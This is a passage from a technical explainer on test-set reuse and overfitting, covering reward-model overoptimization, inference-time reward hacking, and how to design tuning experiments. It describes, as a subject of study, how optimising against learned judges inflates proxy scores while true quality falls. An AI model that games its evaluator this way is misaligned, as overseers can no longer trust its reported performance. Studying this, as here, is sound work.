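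When a test set's answers are correct, the sampling error in a system's score cannot have a heavy tail, because large errors are exponentially rare by Hoeffding's inequality. A heavy tail must come from another source, such as a faulty scorer or an unbounded metric like profit, where one extreme result can dominate the average.

### Errors that depend on the candidate

The reassuring results for normal noise rely on the error being independent of the candidate's quality, and this assumption can fail in ordinary ways.

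Suppose half the developer's prompts have a population score of 70%, and she tests each on all 500 questions. The other half have a population score of 66% but run slowly, so she tests each on only about 60 questions, which raises the noise in their test scores from two percentage points to six. The population score of a prompt picked at random averages 68%. If she picks two at random and keeps the one with the higher test score, the average rises to 68.5%, so a little selection helps. With 100 prompts, however, the winner is nearly always a slow prompt that scored high by chance, and its population score averages about 66%. This happens even though all the noise is normally distributed and no scorer has made a mistake.

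Gui and colleagues prove that, when scores have normally distributed noise whose spread varies with candidate quality, the winner in a very large pool comes from whichever quality level has the most noise. In one of their simulations where selection eventually did harm, the visible score still ranked pairs of candidates correctly about 83% of the time. Good average ranking therefore does not rule out a decline.

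Further tuning can make the chosen system worse even when the error is unbiased. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 for candidates within one unit of the average and zero for everyone else, so it averages zero at every quality level. Only candidates near the average can score above their true quality, so with enough candidates the highest scores come from them. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a case in which a heavy-tailed error depends on the goal in such a way that optimising the score drives the goal to its lowest possible value.

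Errors in the answer key cause a similar problem when scores are high. If 25 of the 500 agreed answers are wrong, a prompt that answers every item correctly scores 95%, and another prompt can score higher only by matching some of the wrong answers. *Preventing “Overfitting” of Cross-Validation data* argues that, when noise has corrupted some of the validation data and there are many hypotheses to choose from, choosing one with a higher validation error can be better than choosing the one with the lowest.

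All of these results concern candidates drawn from one pool, but an adaptive search changes the pool as it goes. As an invented example, suppose a developer testing a prompt on 500 questions adds an instruction that fixes only one question the prompt got wrong. This adds 0.2 points to the visible score. If the longer prompt also breaks 0.1% of all questions, the visible score rises by 0.1 points overall while the population score falls by 0.1. She keeps the instruction because her score improved, and after 30 such instructions the visible score has risen by three points and the population score has fallen by three. The search by Cawley and Talbot that made a classifier slightly worse on fresh items was also adaptive, so it does not contradict the result for normal noise.

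### Optimising against reward models

To observe a decline directly, researchers need to know each candidate's true quality, which is expensive when people have to judge it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a large *reward model*. Chatbot developers often use such models, which learn from people's comparisons of answers to give each answer a score. Gao and colleagues' large model had 6 billion parameters, and they called its score the gold score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, held back 10% for validation, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest.

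They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model generates $n$ answers to a prompt and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the language model itself towards answers with high proxy scores. The proxy score corresponds to the visible score, and the gold score to real performance. In best-of-$n$ sampling, $n$ resembles the tuning budget, except that the proxy makes a new selection for every prompt.

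The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score typically rose and then fell. To compare amounts of optimisation, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-$n$ they calculated it as $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as its square root, the gold score's gain over the original model closely followed

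$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

with separate constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the reinforcement-learning curve at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Since $d$ grows roughly with the square root of $\ln n$, it takes many more answers to move far along the curve: $d$ is 2.4 at $n = 1{,}000$ and only 3.2 at $n = 60{,}000$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to 1,000 answers and then tested it successfully at 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards.

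They point out that independent normal noise could not have produced the decline, for the reason given above. They attribute it mainly to answers unlike those the proxy had seen in training. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps. Kwa and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion. They found mostly light tails in the scores of two open reward models, so they suspect that the errors in Gao and colleagues' experiment depended on the quality of the answers.

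Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$ and allowed more optimisation before the decline. More training data also helped proxies of every size once they had more than about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, they predicted the gold model's preferences little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones gave no benefit. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the amount of data.

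### Later experiments

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and selected among up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score that selection reached grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Increasing $M$ 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%.

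Their theory explains why search cannot make up for missing data. If the gold scores of different answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence and $p$ is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit. The exact form is less certain than the slow growth. In the main experiment $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation and plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels $\log M$ sometimes fitted slightly better.

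Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found declines with a newer kind of reward model, a language model that compares two answers and writes its verdict. They trained story-writing models against such judges and rated the results with a separate 32-billion-parameter gold judge. The ratings were Elo scores, which summarise wins and losses in pairwise comparisons. In one run the gold rating peaked at 803 and ended at 501. Across eight matched settings, models lost an average of 130 points between peak and finish when trained against judges that reasoned before answering, and 60 when trained against judges that answered directly.

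Part of this loss is probably a selection effect, since each peak is the highest of about 47 noisy ratings. A fall of 300 points looks too large for selection alone to explain, but selection may explain the average fall of 60 points.

The reasoning judges had agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, but they produced the lower peak in seven of the eight settings. Raychev and colleagues caution that their gold judge is itself a learned model. A different judge compared 80 pairs of outputs and preferred the direct-answer method's output in 42 of them, close to an even split.

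Other evidence suggests that this rise and fall is far from universal. *Whether or Where?* also covers 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. The top eighth of responses by score had below-average accuracy in only 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of which involved writing code. One of these models did best when choosing between two programs and had lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy when choosing among 32. Three others lowered accuracy as soon as there was any choice, with losses of 8 to 17 points. This fits *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), which derives four possible patterns as selection gets stronger: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and immediate decline.

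### A learned judge and a fixed set of questions

Gao and colleagues describe overfitting a finite sample as a special case of Goodhart's law, but their curves can't be used to predict the effect of reusing a test set. When the questions have correct answers, a larger or fresh sample corrects for a candidate's lucky score. A learned judge that favours long answers, however, will favour them on every new prompt too. Adding prompts measures that preference more precisely but doesn't remove it, so a fresh set scored by the same judge can reproduce the inflated result.

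*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system that looked for defects. Revising the prompt to use a judge's preferred vocabulary raised the share of the system's explanations that the judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the precision of the defects the system identified did not change. The judge's score was therefore badly inflated, though the system had not become less precise. The developer needed a measure that did not depend on the judge to find this out.

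## How is a controlled tuning experiment designed?

A developer can measure how tuning affects her own system if she has a scorer she trusts and many more labelled questions than she tunes on. Suppose she has 10,000. She randomly picks a few hundred to tune on and several thousand to hold out from the search. Because the split is random, the two sets are on average equally hard and have the same proportion of leaked answers. If the system's scores on the two sets keep differing when she repeats the experiment with new random splits, distribution shift and contamination cannot be the reason.

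### The protocol

1. Shuffle the 10,000 questions. Put 5,000 in the fresh set, and use the rest for the visible set and for any training the candidates need. To study test-set size, make visible sets of 125, 500 and 2,000 questions and run a separate search on each.
2. Write down how the search works before it starts. This covers who or what proposes candidates, the starting point, how to break ties, and whether the search sees a total score, a score for each question or the questions themselves.
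3. Run the search to a budget chosen in advance, say 100 candidates, even if the scores stop improving.
4. Record each candidate's score on every visible question. Record its score on every fresh question too, in a file that the search cannot read.
5. Reshuffle the whole pool and start again, with new random seeds and no memory of earlier runs.

One run of 100 candidates also covers every smaller budget, because the leader after ten candidates is the system a ten-candidate search would have chosen. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) follows this pattern, plotting validation and test results side by side over 200 search steps. Methods that plan around their total budget need a separate run for each budget.

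Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, ran this kind of experiment on AI agents that write and train models. For CIFAR-10, they used 50,000 training images, 5,000 validation images and 5,000 holdout images. The agents' workspace did not contain the validation images. An agent could only submit a model and receive either a score or, in another arm, one bit indicating whether the model had beaten the best so far. The holdout images were used only after the search ended. The software enforced these limits, which is safer than instructing agents to follow them.

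Bertran and colleagues also point out that agents can be reset. A human developer who has tuned on one set of questions remembers what worked, so her next run isn't a true repetition. An experiment on human tuning needs a new person for every run.

Scoring 100 candidates on 5,500 questions takes 550,000 answers per run. Scoring candidates on the fresh set only when they take the lead reduces this number. If the candidates are equally good, only about five of the 100 ever take the lead, and a run takes about 76,000 answers. These scores are enough to measure the optimism gap and absolute degradation, but not the selection loss, which also requires fresh scores for the candidates that never led.

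### From records to the three quantities

The optimism gap is the easy one. At each budget, subtract the leader's fresh score from its visible score and average over the runs.

Calculating the selection loss requires the population score of the best candidate tried. The obvious estimate is the highest fresh score, but this is too high for the same reason that the highest visible score is. With 100 equally good, independent candidates and 5,000 fresh questions, the estimated selection loss would be about 1.6 points when the real loss is zero. The developer can instead split the fresh set in half, find the best candidate on one half, and compare it with the chosen system on the other half. This estimate of the loss tends to be too low, because the best candidate on one half may not be the best overall. On average, the real loss lies between the two estimates.

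To measure absolute degradation, the experimenter should average the leader's fresh score over all runs at each budget, then compare budgets chosen beforehand, such as 10 and 100. She should not measure each run's fall from its own peak, because that fall can never be negative. Schneider and colleagues define "overtuning" as such a fall. With 100 equally good candidates and 5,000 fresh questions, noise in the fresh scores would produce an average apparent fall of about 0.7 points.

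The experimenter can also use the records to measure how adaptive the search was, by averaging the visible score minus the fresh score over all candidates, including those not selected. If nothing about the visible set influenced the candidates, this average is zero apart from noise, since each candidate's visible score is unbiased. A positive average means that the candidates were already fitted to the visible questions before one was selected. The rest of the selected candidate's gap comes from choosing the top visible score.

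### Comparison arms

A gap or a decline can have several causes, and the developer needs other arms to separate them.

*Selection on a clean set.* She draws another 500 questions that the search never uses, and at each budget she also picks the candidate that scores best on those. Both picks come from the same candidates, so the difference between their fresh scores is the difference in selection loss. Selecting on any set of 500 questions will sometimes give the wrong candidate, so this arm shows how much worse the visible set has become for selection than an unused set of the same size. If she fixed the candidates beforehand, the two sets should work equally well on average. In that case she can also estimate the optimism gap by subtracting the clean pick's visible score from the winner's visible score, as Fregonara and colleagues do in their paired comparison.

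The clean questions must be added to the existing data, not taken from it. Schneider and colleagues describe a study by Lévesque (2018) that tuned classifiers on 118 datasets. Holding out a separate selection set made the final models worse, probably because it left less data for everything else.

In the *random choice* arm, she picks one of the candidates at random. If the candidates were fixed beforehand, the chosen candidate's visible and fresh scores should agree on average. If they don't, something is wrong with the shuffling or the scoring. This arm also helps explain absolute degradation. If the leader gets worse on fresh questions but a random recent candidate does not, selection is causing the decline. If both get worse, the search has begun to produce worse candidates.

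To create a control with no real differences between candidates, the experimenter can replace the correct answers to yes-or-no questions with coin flips. Every candidate then has a population score of 50%, however the search uses its scores. Selection loss and absolute degradation are zero by construction, so if the analysis shows either one, it is biased. The remaining optimism gap is due to chance and should be about 5.6 points for 100 independent, fixed candidates on 500 questions.

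If the candidates don't depend on the scores, the experimenter can run a version that keeps the real questions. For each question, she shuffles the recorded scores among the candidates. This preserves each question's difficulty but removes the differences in quality between candidates. It also removes the similarity between near-duplicate candidates, so it will overstate the chance gap for a list of light rewordings.

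*Deliberate overfitting.* An experiment that finds no gap may simply be unable to detect one. Fregonara and colleagues checked for this by training on the test items, and Bertran and colleagues by telling agents with access to the validation data to maximise the validation score by any means. These controls produce very large gaps, so they don't show that the experiment could detect a small one. The majority vote of random answer sheets is a useful control because theory predicts the size of the gap it produces. On 500 coin-flip questions, it should inflate the score by about 14 points with 100 sheets and by between four and five points with ten. The vote tests only whether the experiment can detect an optimism gap. To test whether it can detect absolute degradation, the developer can add a bug to the visible scorer that gives 1% of candidates a perfect score, and leave the fresh scorer unchanged.

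She might also want to know whether keeping the visible set *fixed* does any harm. *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (2024) compared fixed splits with a new split into training and validation data for every configuration. The new splits often gave final models that did better on unseen data, especially where the search otherwise relied on a single validation set. She could add an arm that uses new splits to measure how much keeping the set fixed lowers the population score.

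### How many runs, and why each needs new questions

Take a system with a population score of 70%, 500 visible questions and 5,000 fresh ones. The two scores have independent errors, so the standard error of the gap in one run is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{500}+\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{5{,}000}} \approx 2.15 \text{ points}.$$

Nearly all of this comes from the visible set. Even 50,000 fresh questions would only reduce it to 2.06.

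To have an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 2 points with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the developer needs about

$$\left(1.96+0.84\right)^2\left(\frac{2.15}{2}\right)^2 \approx 9.1$$

runs, so ten in practice. (A $t$-test, which estimates the spread from the runs themselves, needs one or two more.) Detecting a gap of one point takes 37 runs, and half a point takes about 146. These numbers are somewhat pessimistic when the winner comes from many independent candidates, because the largest of many errors varies less than a single error does.

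The calculation assumes that every run uses a new visible set. It would be tempting to keep one set and only change the random seeds, but then every run has the same lucky and unlucky questions, and averaging cannot remove an error that all the runs share. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, make the general point with a formula. If one run has variance $V$ and any two runs have correlation $\rho$, the average of $R$ runs has variance

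$$\frac{V}{R}+\frac{R-1}{R}\,\rho V,$$

which approaches $\rho V$ instead of zero as $R$ grows. With a correlation of 0.8, ten runs on the same questions would have a standard error of 1.95 points, compared with 0.68 for ten independent runs. A thousand runs would only bring it down to 1.92.

Bouthillier and colleagues measured how much each source of randomness affects scores on five tasks covering images, language and protein binding. They trained models 200 times while varying one source and holding the others fixed. Resampling the data changed the scores most. Random starting weights generally produced less than half as much variance, and repeating the hyperparameter search produced about as much as the starting weights. On the three classification tasks, the formula $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ matched the variation from data sampling reasonably well, which supports using it to plan experiments.

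They then averaged up to 100 runs that differed only in their starting weights. Even on the task where this worked best, the average was only about as precise as the average of two fully independent runs. Varying everything except the hyperparameter search was much better, and it took 21 hours instead of 1,070. The developer can't use this faster method, because it reuses the settings from a single search and she wants to study the search itself.

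The fresh set should change as well. If the experimenter redraws the visible set but keeps the same 5,000 fresh questions, their sampling error hardly changes from run to run. The standard error after ten runs could then be as high as 0.92 points, which would cut the chance of detecting a two-point gap from about 84% to 59%. Reshuffling the whole pool avoids this because, for a system fixed beforehand, the gaps from two independent shuffles are uncorrelated, even though the sets overlap.

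Detecting absolute degradation requires a separate sample-size calculation. The leaders after 10 and 100 candidates answer the same fresh questions, so much of the sampling error cancels in the difference between their scores. If exactly one of them is right on 20% of 5,000 questions, the standard error of that difference is about $\sqrt{0.2/5{,}000}$, or 0.63 points. But the true change also varies between runs, because different visible sets lead to different winners. If its standard deviation across runs is two points, detecting an average fall of one point takes about 35 runs.

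An average fall of one point could mean a small loss in every run or a large loss in a few. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend also reporting how often one procedure beats the other, and in their simulations they count 75% as a meaningful advantage. In this experiment, the equivalent measure would be the share of runs in which the leader after 100 candidates does worse on fresh questions than the leader after ten. For the same average fall, a steady decline would produce a higher share than a rare scoring bug.

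### The score-table shortcut

Non-adaptive tuning takes far less computation to study. Suppose the developer writes 200 prompts before seeing any scores. She runs each prompt once on all 10,000 questions and stores the two million scores in a table, with a row for each prompt and a column for each question. To imitate one tuning run, she does the following.

1. She draws $k$ rows and $n$ columns at random.
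2. She picks the row with the highest average in those columns.
3. She subtracts that row's average in the remaining columns from its average in the chosen ones.

She can do this thousands of times for every combination of $k$ and $n$ without calling the model again. She would have tried the same prompts whichever 500 questions she had made visible, so the scores she needs are already in the table.

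*Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues, 2017) uses a version of this to correct inflated cross-validation scores. The method draws items from the stored predictions with replacement, chooses the best configuration on those items, scores it on the items left out, and averages the scores over a few hundred repetitions. The usual alternative, nested cross-validation, repeats the whole search inside every fold. With ten folds and 100 configurations, it requires training on the order of 10,000 models, whereas producing the stored predictions requires about 1,000. Tsamardinos and colleagues found the two methods estimated the bias about equally well.

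Thousands of resplits remove the luck of the split, but the evidence still comes from the same 200 prompts and 10,000 questions. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) resplits a stored table 100,000 times to get a reference value, which it distinguishes from performance on fresh items. Shuffling only the rows would be weaker still, because it changes the order of the candidates without creating a new visible set, although Schneider and colleagues note that stored results from a fixed grid of settings can simulate random search.

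The shortcut fails for adaptive tuning because each new prompt depends on how the earlier ones scored. If prompt C scores best on the original questions, the developer writes D as a variation on C. On another 500 questions, B might have scored best, and she would have written a variation on B that isn't in the table.

The other problem is that D already contains information about the original questions, and resplitting puts those questions on both sides. Suppose adaptive tuning has inflated D's score on the original 500 questions by three points, and the table contains those 500 plus 5,000 others. In a random resplit, the original questions make up about 9% of each side, so the inflation adds roughly 0.27 points to both scores and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The difference would therefore exclude the adaptive part of the gap, however large it was.

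Zhang, Zhou and colleagues therefore restrict their guarantees to a completed search with a frozen shortlist, which they score on questions that the tuner did not use. To measure the effect of an adaptive search, the developer has to rerun it on every new visible set, unless the table covers every candidate the search could propose, as it might for a small grid of settings. She can then use the table to replay the search on any split. This doesn't work for models whose training stops when the visible score peaks, because the candidates must stay the same across splits.

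### Estimating how the gap grows

In theory, the worst-case error grows like $\sqrt{\log k/n}$ for fixed candidates and like $\sqrt{k/n}$ for adaptive ones. Both formulas depend on $n$ in the same way, so only changes in $k$ can tell them apart. Suppose the gap is 2 points after ten candidates. The possible growth curves then predict these gaps:

| Candidates tried ($k$) | Growth like $m_k$ | Growth like $\sqrt{\log k}$ | Growth like $\sqrt{k}$ |
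|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 20.0 |

The multiplier $m_k$, the average of the largest of $k$ normal draws, is a better choice for the slow curve than $\sqrt{\log k}$. It approaches $\sqrt{2\log k}$ only gradually and rises faster over these budgets. Someone who fitted $\sqrt{\log k}$ to a plain random search would therefore find unexplained growth and might attribute it to adaptivity.

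Telling the curves apart takes more runs than the table suggests. If the gap follows $m_k$, the developer wants to reject the claim that the gap at 100 candidates is $\sqrt{10}$ times the gap at 10. Multiplying the gap at 10 also multiplies its error, so with 500 visible questions she needs about 23 runs if the errors at the two budgets have a correlation of 0.8, and about 43 if they are independent. Comparing 10 with 1,000 candidates takes only 13 to 15 runs because the predictions are much further apart, so a wide range of budgets is more useful than many closely spaced ones.

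Varying $n$ as well shows whether the candidates really differ in quality. For equally good candidates, using four times as many questions halves the gap. If the candidates' population scores have a standard deviation of three points, however, the earlier formulas give a gap of 2.9 points for 100 candidates on 500 questions and only 0.8 points on 2,000. The gap shrinks faster because the extra questions allow real quality to decide the winner more often. The fit should therefore estimate the exponent of $n$ instead of fixing it at one half:

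$$\log(\text{gap}) = a + b\log k - c\log n.$$

Growth like $\sqrt{k}$ corresponds to $b = 0.5$ at every budget. If the gap follows $m_k$, the slope is smaller and keeps falling as $k$ grows, so a single value of $b$ won't describe it well.

The gaps at different budgets within a run share the same questions, so the developer should resample whole runs, not individual points, to get a confidence interval for the fit. A harder test is to fit the curves up to 100 candidates and see which one best predicts the gap at 1,000. If $m_k$ does best, the search did not gain much from the quirks of the visible questions, though it may still have been adaptive.

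### Random outputs and related questions

A language model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Suppose a prompt has a 90% chance of success on half the questions and 50% on the other half. Its population score is 70%, and the variance of a single answer's score is 0.21, of which 0.04 comes from differences between questions and 0.17 from the randomness of the outputs. Averaging five answers per question reduces the variance to $0.04 + 0.17/5 = 0.074$, and the standard error on 500 questions falls from 2.05 points to 1.22. If the model always gave the same answer to the same question, repetition would not reduce the standard error.

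Randomness in a model's outputs can inflate a score even when every run uses the same prompt. If the developer ran this prompt 100 times on the same 500 questions and reported the best run, she would overstate its accuracy by about 4.6 points. She can separate this effect from the effect of the choice of questions by running the chosen prompt on the visible set again. The drop from the original score to the new one comes from randomness in the outputs. Any remaining difference between the new visible score and the score on fresh questions comes from the choice of questions.

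The formulas so far also require the questions to be independent, which they aren't if ten of them concern the same article. With $m$ questions per article and a correlation of $c$ between scores on questions about the same article, the variance is $1+(m-1)c$ times as large. If 500 questions come from 50 articles and the correlation is 0.2, the variance is 2.8 times as large. The test set is as informative as 179 independent questions, and the standard error is 3.4 points instead of 2.05.

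Assigning individual questions at random would put questions about the same article in both the tuning set and the fresh set. A prompt tuned to an article's quirks would then do well on the fresh questions too, and the gap between the two scores would look too small. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, avoided this by assigning whole topics to each set, with 24 training tasks on 12 topics, 24 validation tasks on another 12, and 500 test tasks on 254 others. Dividing by topic is right if users will ask about new topics, but dividing by question is more realistic if they will ask new questions about the same articles.

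Lumer and colleagues also repeated the search with three random seeds, keeping the rest of the configuration the same. This shows how much the result varies between runs of the search, but not how much it would vary with a different set of 24 validation tasks.

### Keeping the fresh set fresh

Fresh questions are no longer an independent check once the developer acts on their scores. For example, she might finish ten runs, find no decline, and double the budget to see whether one appears, or she might drop a run because its fresh score looks odd. The search still doesn't use the fresh questions, but she is using them to choose between versions of the experiment. If she reports the version with the clearest decline, she is selecting a result by its test score, which is the mistake she set out to measure.

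She can avoid most of this by setting aside a few hundred questions for pilot runs and perhaps 2,000 more before the first shuffle. She uses the pilot questions to find bugs, estimate the variation between runs and choose the budgets. She then writes down the main comparison, the number of runs and the reasons for excluding a run, and has the software withhold every fresh score until the last run ends. If she thinks of a better design after seeing the results, she can test it on the 2,000 unused questions.

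If the pool comes from a public benchmark, other people may already have tuned the underlying model or its standard settings on all of it. Shuffling spreads the effect of that earlier tuning evenly over both sets, so the experiment measures only the damage from the new search, and even the scores on the fresh set may be too high.

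## What happens when hyperparameter searches and AI agents tune against a test score?

Random hyperparameter search is the simplest real case of tuning, because the candidates don't depend on the scores. Fregonara and colleagues used it to measure how much a researcher gains by choosing settings on the test set instead of a validation set. They trained 36,000 models, using 30 runs of 30 random configurations for each of eight architectures on each of five benchmarks. The benchmarks were CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D (a small set of one-dimensional signals modelled on handwritten digits) and three GLUE tasks. In the GLUE tasks, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC) or whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

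### Choosing settings by test accuracy

Every run started with a new split. Fregonara and colleagues drew a training set from the benchmark's whole pool with replacement, which on average leaves out about 37% of the items. They divided the leftover items at random into a validation set and a test set of equal size, trained all 30 configurations, and scored every model on both sets. Then they made two picks from the same 30 models, one with the highest validation accuracy and one with the highest test accuracy, and compared them on the test set:

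$$\Delta = A_{\text{test}}(\text{test pick}) - A_{\text{test}}(\text{validation pick}).$$

The test pick has the highest test accuracy of the 30 by definition, so $\Delta$ can't be negative. This makes it different from the optimism gap, which is negative in any run where the visible items happen to be hard enough. The two are equal on average in this design because the candidates were fixed beforehand and the validation and test sets are the same size. But $\Delta$ gives no information about selection loss, or about whether the chosen model gets worse as the budget grows.

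The table compares the average $\Delta$ with the gap that chance would produce if all 30 candidates were equally good and their errors independent. The chance column uses $s\,m_k$ with $m_{30} = 2.04$ and each benchmark's average accuracy.

| Benchmark | Test items per run | Average $\Delta$ (points) | Range over eight architectures | Chance gap | Runs with $\Delta = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
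| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.08–0.18 | 0.5 | 48% |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.6 | 0.2–0.9 | 1.8 | 20% |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.3 | 1.0–1.6 | 2.7 | 13% |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.1 | 0.7–1.6 | 3.7 | 41% |
| RTE | 509 | 1.8 | 1.3–2.8 | 4.2 | 26% |

The gaps mostly shrink as the test set grows, and they are between a quarter and a half of the chance figure. The candidates were neither independent nor equally good. Often one of the 30 configurations was clearly the best and scored highest on both sets, which accounts for nearly all the runs with no gap.

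Fregonara and colleagues report that the overfitting was statistically significant for all 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark, but the sizes in the table are much more informative. Their test uses a "win probability", the share of runs with $\Delta > 0$ plus half the share with $\Delta = 0$. Since $\Delta$ is never negative, the win probability can't fall below 0.5, and they call the result significant when its 95% bootstrap interval lies entirely above 0.5. Four positive runs out of 30 are enough, because a bootstrap sample of 30 runs would then consist only of ties with probability $(26/30)^{30}$, or 1.4%, which is below the 2.5% cut-off. So the test detects that two finite sets of items sometimes favour different models, which few people would have doubted. Most architectures passed it with about three configurations per run, and those on CIFAR-10 with about 13.

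The average gap was smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation in 35 of the 40 combinations, so rerunning the whole pipeline with a new split and new seeds would typically change the score by more than the gap. But this noise lowers a score as often as it raises it, while tuning on the test set can only raise it. On MRPC, the small DeBERTa model averaged 86.2% and RoBERTa 86.0% when both used the validation set. If RoBERTa's developers alone had tuned on the test set, they would have reported 87.1% and appeared to be ahead by nearly a point.

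When every architecture was tuned on the test set, the rankings barely changed. They were identical on CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D and RTE, while on MRPC and CoLA one adjacent pair swapped places, with gaps of only 0.30 and 0.14 points respectively. This is good evidence that equal amounts of test tuning leave a comparison roughly intact. However, the rankings used averages over 30 runs, and every architecture got the same 30 tries. A real leaderboard usually has one run per entry and very unequal numbers of tries, so its order would be less stable.

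Another check used CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 images that other researchers collected later to replicate CIFAR-10. The validation picks averaged 86.16% on it and the test picks 86.12%. The test picks' extra 0.12 points on the original test set therefore came from luck that did not carry over, but the models were no worse. Picking on CIFAR-10.1 itself raised the score there to 86.55%. That gain is three to four times the gap on the original test sets. The formula for chance gaps predicts this difference quite well, because a score at this accuracy on 2,000 images has a standard error about 3.4 times as large.

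Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should be free to tune on test data as long as they report it openly. Their experiment supports this for one random search with a small budget, where every competitor does the same. They acknowledge these limits and add that a single search doesn't capture the effects that build up when many groups reuse one benchmark for years. When they reran one MNIST-1D network with 100 configurations, both rules picked the same configuration in 16 of 30 runs, compared with 17 in the main experiment. But they also enlarged the validation and test sets to 10,000 items each, which counteracts the effect of a bigger budget, so the rerun doesn't isolate that effect.

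### Losing a better setting

An inflated score matters less to a developer than ending up with a worse model. Schneider and colleagues looked for this in seven public collections of hyperparameter searches, all of which used random search or a fixed grid and recorded a validation and a test score for every configuration. Their "overtuning" compares the current leader with the best earlier leader. To put different tasks on one scale, they divide it by the most that the search had gained. If $E$ is the test error, then

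$$\text{relative overtuning} = \frac{E_{\text{current leader}} - E_{\text{best leader so far}}}{E_{\text{first setting}} - E_{\text{best leader so far}}}.$$

Suppose the first setting has an error of 30%, a later leader gets 20%, and the final leader gets 22%. The search lowered the error by ten points and then raised it by two, so its relative overtuning is 0.2. A value above 1 means the final model is worse than the first setting, which Schneider and colleagues call severe.

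About 60% of searches showed no overtuning, 70% kept it below 0.1, and 10% had severe overtuning. The FCNet collection had almost none, while in two other collections more than half the searches overtuned and over 15% did so severely.

These shares exclude the 38.5% of searches whose best leader improved the test score by less than 0.001. Schneider and colleagues dropped them because the ratio becomes very large when a search gains almost nothing. The 10% of remaining searches that ended below their starting point make up about 6% of all searches. The true share could be considerably higher, because in some of the dropped searches the first setting was already the best leader, and from there a search can only stay level or get worse. Noise in the test scores has the opposite effect, because it inflates any fall measured from a search's own peak. Most of the remaining searches still ended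 with a better model than the first setting.

#### What raises the risk

Schneider and colleagues looked for risk factors for overtuning in the collection with the most systematic design. It has 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each, covering four learning algorithms, three scoring metrics, three dataset sizes and four ways of making the visible set, on ten classification problems with ten repetitions. They fitted one statistical model for whether overtuning occurred and another for its size when it did.

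The choice of algorithm mattered most. The odds of any overtuning were about three times as high for a neural network as for the elastic net, a linear model that penalises large coefficients. They were about four times as high for XGBoost and five times as high for CatBoost, which both build ensembles of decision trees. Having 5,000 observations instead of 500 roughly halved the odds, and using five repeats of five-fold cross-validation instead of a single holdout set cut them by almost 40%. The odds rose at first as the search tried more configurations, but in the fitted curve they levelled off at about 380 of the 500.

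They also modelled the optimism gap and the selection loss at the end of each search. For the elastic net with accuracy as the metric, 500 observations and a single holdout set of 100, the gap was about 3.0 points and the selection loss 1.1 points. For CatBoost, the figures were about 5.1 and 1.8. Using 5,000 observations lowered the gap by 2.6 points and the loss by 1.0. These figures are rough because the model adds separate effects and averages them over metrics with different scales. The larger datasets also gave the algorithms more training data, so the improvement is not purely due to a larger visible set.

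Drawing a new holdout split for every configuration, rather than reusing one, increased the optimism gap by 5.5 points but reduced the selection loss by 0.6 points when the metric was the area under the ROC curve (the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one). With new splits, each configuration's score has its own random error, so the winning score is more inflated, but the search can't repeatedly favour configurations that happen to suit one split. A developer who chose the procedure with the smaller optimism gap would therefore choose the wrong one. Across all metrics and validation methods, however, new splits slightly increased overtuning, so the benefit is specific to weak validation.

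### Bayesian optimisation

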